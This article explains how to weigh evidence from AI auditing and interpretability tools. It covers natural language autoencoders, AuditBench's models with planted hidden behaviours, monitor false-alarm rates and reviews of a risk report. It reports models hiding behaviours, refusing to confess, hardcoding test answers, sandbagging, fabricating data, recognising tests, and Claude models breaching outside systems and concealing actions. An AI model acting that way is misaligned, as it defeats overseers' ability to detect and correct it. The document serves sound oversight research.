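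Support from the text doesn't make a claim true of the activation either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, in which case the score would be the same whether the claim about the decision was true, false or missing.

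Researchers can try to test such claims by intervening on the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show that the activation is connected with the behaviour, but not that it plays the exact role the description gives it. Their objection is strongest for claims about hidden motives, because researchers seldom have an independent way to check them.

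Two rough signs of a claim's reliability don't require an intervention. The first is how broad the claim is. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. The second is whether the claim recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims were more often true. This resembles the agreement score for oracles, but nobody has yet turned it into a calibrated probability. Deleting a claim to see whether the reconstruction gets worse is a weak check. Deleting true claims worsens it more on average, but the results for individual claims are noisy.

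### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor making a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right cancel out when averaged. The best single guess is therefore no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

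The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor is trained to remove the noise at many noise levels. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, the description "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". The table compares the two methods on the same target models.

| Target model | Claims without support, single guess | Claims without support, Flow-NLA | Behaviour predicted (F1), single guess | Behaviour predicted (F1), Flow-NLA |
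|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 69.6% |

Flow-NLA mostly prevented the increase in unsupported claims during training, with little loss of predictive value. But well over half the claims still lacked support. The new reward does not measure whether a claim is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor unsupported wording.

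Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, add such a check. A judge rewards claims that match the text or its likely continuations and penalises those that don't. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague and hedged. A vague description is a poor substitute for abstention because it still looks like an answer. They therefore applied the reward only for a short phase at the end of training, which made the checkable claims more accurate without making the text much vaguer. The judge can't check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewards nor penalises them. The reward therefore doesn't directly affect the claims an auditor would most like to rely on.

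Bazzani and Mossing also ran an NLA on cases with nothing to find. In their test, a model was given an impossible clerical task, invented the missing information and didn't admit it. They sampled 48 descriptions of the activations around the invented value and counted how many indicated that the model had made it up. On transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of descriptions still indicated that the model had made something up.

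How much that 1% matters depends on how the auditor combines the descriptions. If the errors were independent, flagging every transcript with at least one mention of fabrication in 48 descriptions would flag about 38% of honest transcripts, while requiring at least three mentions would flag about 1%. Descriptions of the same activation probably share some errors, so an auditor should measure the whole rule's false-alarm rate on honest transcripts instead of calculating it from the rate for one description.

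## Weighing a tool's report in an audit for hidden behaviour

An auditor can calculate how much a tool's report should change their opinion if they know how often the tool flags models that have a hidden behaviour and how often it flags models that don't. Published tests of auditing tools usually include only one of these rates.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model secretly favours one country in policy discussions. As odds, this is 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the tool's report:

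likelihood ratio = (probability of the report if the behaviour is present) / (probability of the report if it is absent)

Suppose 5% of models have the behaviour, which is odds of 1 to 19, and a tool flags 60% of models with it and 5% of models without it. A finding then has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, which raises the odds to 12 to 19, a probability of 39%. A report of "nothing found" has a ratio of 40/95, or 0.42, which lowers the probability from 5% to about 2%.

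| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a finding | Probability after "nothing found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names something | 100% | 100% | 5% | Never occurs |
| Sensitive | 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2% |

A finding from the tool that always names something has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the auditor's estimate should stay at 5%. The sensitive tool's findings are weak evidence because it raises many false alarms, but its empty reports are more reassuring than the strict tool's because it misses less.

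These rates must describe the whole procedure, including the analyst's choice of settings, which often changed the result in Mahale's grid. Suppose an analyst runs the strict tool with ten different settings and reports a finding if any run produces one. If the runs are independent, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 40% and the detection rate to nearly 100%, so the likelihood ratio of a finding drops from 12 to 2.5.

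An auditor can also convert a confidence score into a likelihood ratio. Suppose half the models in a benchmark have a hidden behaviour, and 80% of those a tool flags at "80% confidence" have one. The flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If a model has a 5% prior probability of hidden behaviour, the same report raises it to about 17%, not 80%.

An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios from several tools only if the tools make their mistakes independently. If the sensitive and strict tools both flag a model, the combined ratio could be as high as 36, which would put the probability of hidden behaviour at 65%. But if both tools rely on the same sparse autoencoder and a misleading feature triggers both, the second finding adds little evidence.

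### When the behaviour is already known

A tool that can't report "nothing found" may still help an auditor who has other evidence that the behaviour exists. Suppose that in models with a planted site, a tool ranks the right attention head in its top 16 out of 1,024 in 70% of cases. If an auditor is sure there is such a head, the top 16 have a 70% chance of including it, compared with 1.6% for 16 heads picked at random. If the auditor thinks there is only a 5% chance of a site, the chance that the tool has found one is 3.5%, even if the ranking looks convincing.

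Such tools are a natural fit for investigating known incidents. Lindsey gives these investigations as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The transcripts already show that this behaviour occurred, but investigators also want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the context drove its decisions.

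The tool's report can still be wrong about the cause. To check, investigators could run the same analysis on transcripts from similar tasks in which the model behaved well. If a feature is just as active in those transcripts, it doesn't explain why the model misbehaved in the other cases.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, the largest test of auditing tools on hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another adds hidden messages about AI welfare when the context suggests it is producing training data.

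They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on fictional documents that describe the model's behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on non-confessing answers or KTO, which also penalises confessions. Combining these methods gives four models for each behaviour.

The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

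Black-box tools use only the model's text, while white-box tools read or change its activations. Some black-box tools were "scaffolded", meaning that another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the responses.

| Configuration | What it adds to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
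| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The agent supplies the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | One attempt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | Replies with an "honesty" direction added to the activations | 22.3% |

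The other four white-box tools were a second steering method, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations as if they came from the last layer. The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained.

| Training | White-box tools compared with chat only |
|---|---|
| Documents, then supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% against 40.2% |
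| Conversations, then supervised fine-tuning | Both about 34% |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations, then KTO | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

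Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. The agent may not use the tool enough, may follow misleading output, or may fail to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoded answers.

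The tools' design may also have disadvantaged some white-box methods. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens returned results from 50 fixed, generic prompts, and the agent couldn't apply them to its own prompts. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of particular legislation, its features may be inactive on generic questions. The agent could, however, give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to explore. The results therefore show that these white-box tools were less useful to this agent, but not that activations contain less evidence than text. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less for more capable agents.

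### The missing false-alarm rate

AuditBench measures detection but not false alarms, because all 56 models in the audits had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used the unaltered Llama model to check how strongly it showed each behaviour without being trained to, but they did not have the agent audit it.

The instructions also ruled out an empty report in practice. They told the agent that the model had a planted behaviour, reminded it of this during the investigation, and encouraged it to finish with close to ten predictions if the evidence supported that many. An agent with these instructions would probably report something about an unaltered model too. Even in a successful run, most of ten distinct predictions must be about something other than the planted behaviour, though some may describe real quirks of the original Llama model.

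The existing runs could still supply a false-alarm rate for each behaviour, because only four of the 56 models have any given behaviour and the other 52 can serve as controls. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs (94%). If it also predicted that behaviour for 5% of the models without it, the likelihood ratio would be about 19, enough to raise a 5% prior to 50%. If the agent predicted it for half of those models, the ratio would be only 1.9, and the same prior would rise to 9%.

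Behaviours like flattery would be harder to score, because an ordinary chatbot may flatter users even if nobody planted that behaviour. Deciding whether a model has *any* hidden behaviour would also require models without one.

As in the earlier backdoor benchmark, the unaltered models need almost the same training as the altered ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a bug in their data had taught many of the KTO models to add a made-up user message after their own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If a benchmark compared models with such a bug to the original Llama, a tool could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the bug alone.

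A few controls are not enough to show that a tool rarely raises false alarms. If it raises none on ten unaltered models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. With a detection rate of 60%, a finding might then have a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, which would raise a 5% prior to 11%.

In some auditing games, teams must work out which models have been altered and how. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. This kind of game can measure false alarms if it includes harmless models and the teams don't know how many there are.

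### Models that won't explain themselves

White-box tools should matter most when a model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B. Each version is given ten labelled facts and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule that uses one to four of those facts.

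A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third were not trained to explain it. An AI agent received ten of a model's decisions, usually along with one tool's output, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows the agent's average accuracy.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
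|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is similar to the gradient method but uses different rules to pass the signal back through the network. It was the most useful white-box tool in all three groups, but when the model's self-explanation was correct, reading it worked better.

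A simple program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well in one group, the models with misleading explanations, where it reached 78.5% accuracy. It searched for decision trees that fit the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. But the program was given the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

The tools seem to differ because their scores measure different things. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to five of the facts. With relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in scores, beyond what the fact's name and value explained. With the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the fact's name explained 47%. Much of the logit lens output therefore depended on which facts were in the question, whatever rule the model had learned. Some saliency maps had the same defect,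 tracing the edges in a photograph whether the network was trained or random.

Pando also can't measure how often a tool would lead the agent to invent a rule, because every model in it has one. Each model does contain negative cases, since most of the ten facts are irrelevant. When Zhong and colleagues used the scores to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, relevance patching and the gradient both had an AUROC above 0.79, while the autoencoder was at chance, about 0.50. This is evidence that the gradient methods can show which facts a rule uses once an auditor knows the rule exists.

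Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add to what the auditor already has. If I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's decision, beyond the observed decisions, the model's explanation and the new input, then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is in natural units of information. If the output only repeats what the auditor already knows, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. The same is true of likelihood ratios. A tool that flags a model because of the same suspicious replies the auditor has already read shouldn't raise the probability a second time.

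### Monitors with a chosen false-alarm rate

Probes used as monitors have the opposite problem from the tools in AuditBench, because their false-alarm rate is easy to measure but their detection rate is not. A monitor scores each conversation and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer can run the monitor on 100,000 harmless conversations and choose the score that only 100 of them exceed. The monitor will then raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of similar conversations and report nothing on the rest.

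The harmless conversations serve as a null model, and a company with millions of users has plenty of them. To measure the detection rate, the developer needs examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, which are rare or may not exist yet. Examples the developer creates may be easier to detect than real ones. The false-alarm rate may also change when people start using the model differently, so the developer has to keep measuring it.

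A monitor with a very low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are harmful, and the monitor detects 60% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 6 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 600, but the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000, so only about 0.6% of the alarms are real. Developers therefore usually need a more intensive second check on the flagged conversations.

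Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with two such stages, although the search examined text instead of activations. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident.

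Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents again, which serves as a positive control, but its detection rate could still be as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident. The result is still much more reassuring than the first scan's because the search covered far more places.

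Monitors that read activations may become more important as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also writes that the interpretability tools behind Anthropic's monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a monitor can therefore justify a closer look, but an auditor still needs other safeguards when the monitor raises no alarm.

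### How reviewers treat a clean result

The detection rate also matters when a company argues that its models are safe because its tests found nothing seriously wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company would very likely have noticed severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which tests directly for misaligned behaviour.

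The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the detection rate falls, and nothing in the results shows that this happened.

METR (2026), an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, had raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. These misses suggested that the assessment might have missed other behaviours of the same kind.

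METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This is independent evidence, but weak for behaviours a model would show only in rare circumstances.

In October, three METR researchers assessed the August report's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

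An auditor can think a danger is unlikely for other reasons and still give little weight to a search that didn't find it. But confidence based on the model's limited capabilities won't carry over to a more capable model, whereas a search with a high detection rate could be repeated on one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

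### The cost of silence and the cost of a false site

One could argue that an auditing tool should never report that it found nothing, because overlooking a dangerous behaviour is much worse than following a false lead. Suppose that missing a hidden behaviour is 100 times as bad as having to do a full investigation, and that an investigation always finds the behaviour if it is there. The auditor should then investigate whenever the probability of a hidden behaviour is above 1%.

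With a 5% prior, the strict tool from the first table would not change this decision. The probability is 39% after a finding and 2% after an empty report, so the auditor should investigate either way. An empty report from the sensitive tool lowers the probability to 0.7%, which is low enough to skip the investigation. The table gives the expected loss for 1,000 models, counting each investigation as 1 and each miss as 100.

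| Policy | Investigations | Missed behaviours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Investigate what the sensitive tool flags | 330 | 5 | 830 |
| Investigate what the strict tool flags | 78 | 20 | 2,078 |

Trusting the strict tool when it reports nothing costs twice as much as having no tool. A tool that always reports something doesn't reduce the cost, since the auditor would investigate every model.

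A more drastic response, such as withdrawing a model from use, requires a higher probability that the hidden behaviour exists. If withdrawal does a fifth as much harm as missing the behaviour, that probability has to be above 20%. Of the two tools, only the strict one produces findings strong enough to justify withdrawal. An auditor could use the sensitive tool to decide which models to investigate, and require stronger evidence before withdrawing one.

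These calculations give a false lead a fixed penalty, but it can also reduce the chance of finding the real problem. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating it. On models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, the agent's success rate was 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone, and 5 points lower with the Petri summaries. Agents that read those summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

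The same experiments show how a tool that reports too little can withhold useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the sparse autoencoder's output by how well the active features at each token fitted a common theme. A low threshold would have passed too much noise to the agent, while a high one removed too many useful tokens. They chose an intermediate threshold by testing it on models with planted behaviours. Such tests can show how much evidence the filter preserves, but not how much misleading evidence it lets through when a model has no hidden behaviour.

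A false site can also lead a developer to make the wrong repair. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. In the simplified training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so a neuron that makes the output masculine could be responding to the profession or to the person's gender.

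Suppose a tool auditing a translation model for gender bias reports a feature that is active on sentences about male doctors. The feature is evidence of bias if it responds to the profession. But if it responds to gender, it may be doing what the translation requires, and disabling it to remove the bias could cause errors in sentences that state that the doctor is a man. Testing the feature on sentences about female doctors or men in other professions would distinguish the two explanations.

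A repair can also appear to work when it has fixed only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that didn't generalise to ordinary web text. A developer who edited such a feature and tested only chats might wrongly conclude that the edit worked everywhere. If several pathways can produce the behaviour, it could also return through one that the tool didn't identify. This false reassurance may be worse than an empty report, because it gives the developer a reason to stop looking.

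A tool could report "nothing above the threshold" and still list its strongest candidate, along with the share of unaltered models whose best candidate scores at least as high. If that share is 40%, an auditor with time to spare could check the candidate, but a developer would have little reason to edit the model because of it.
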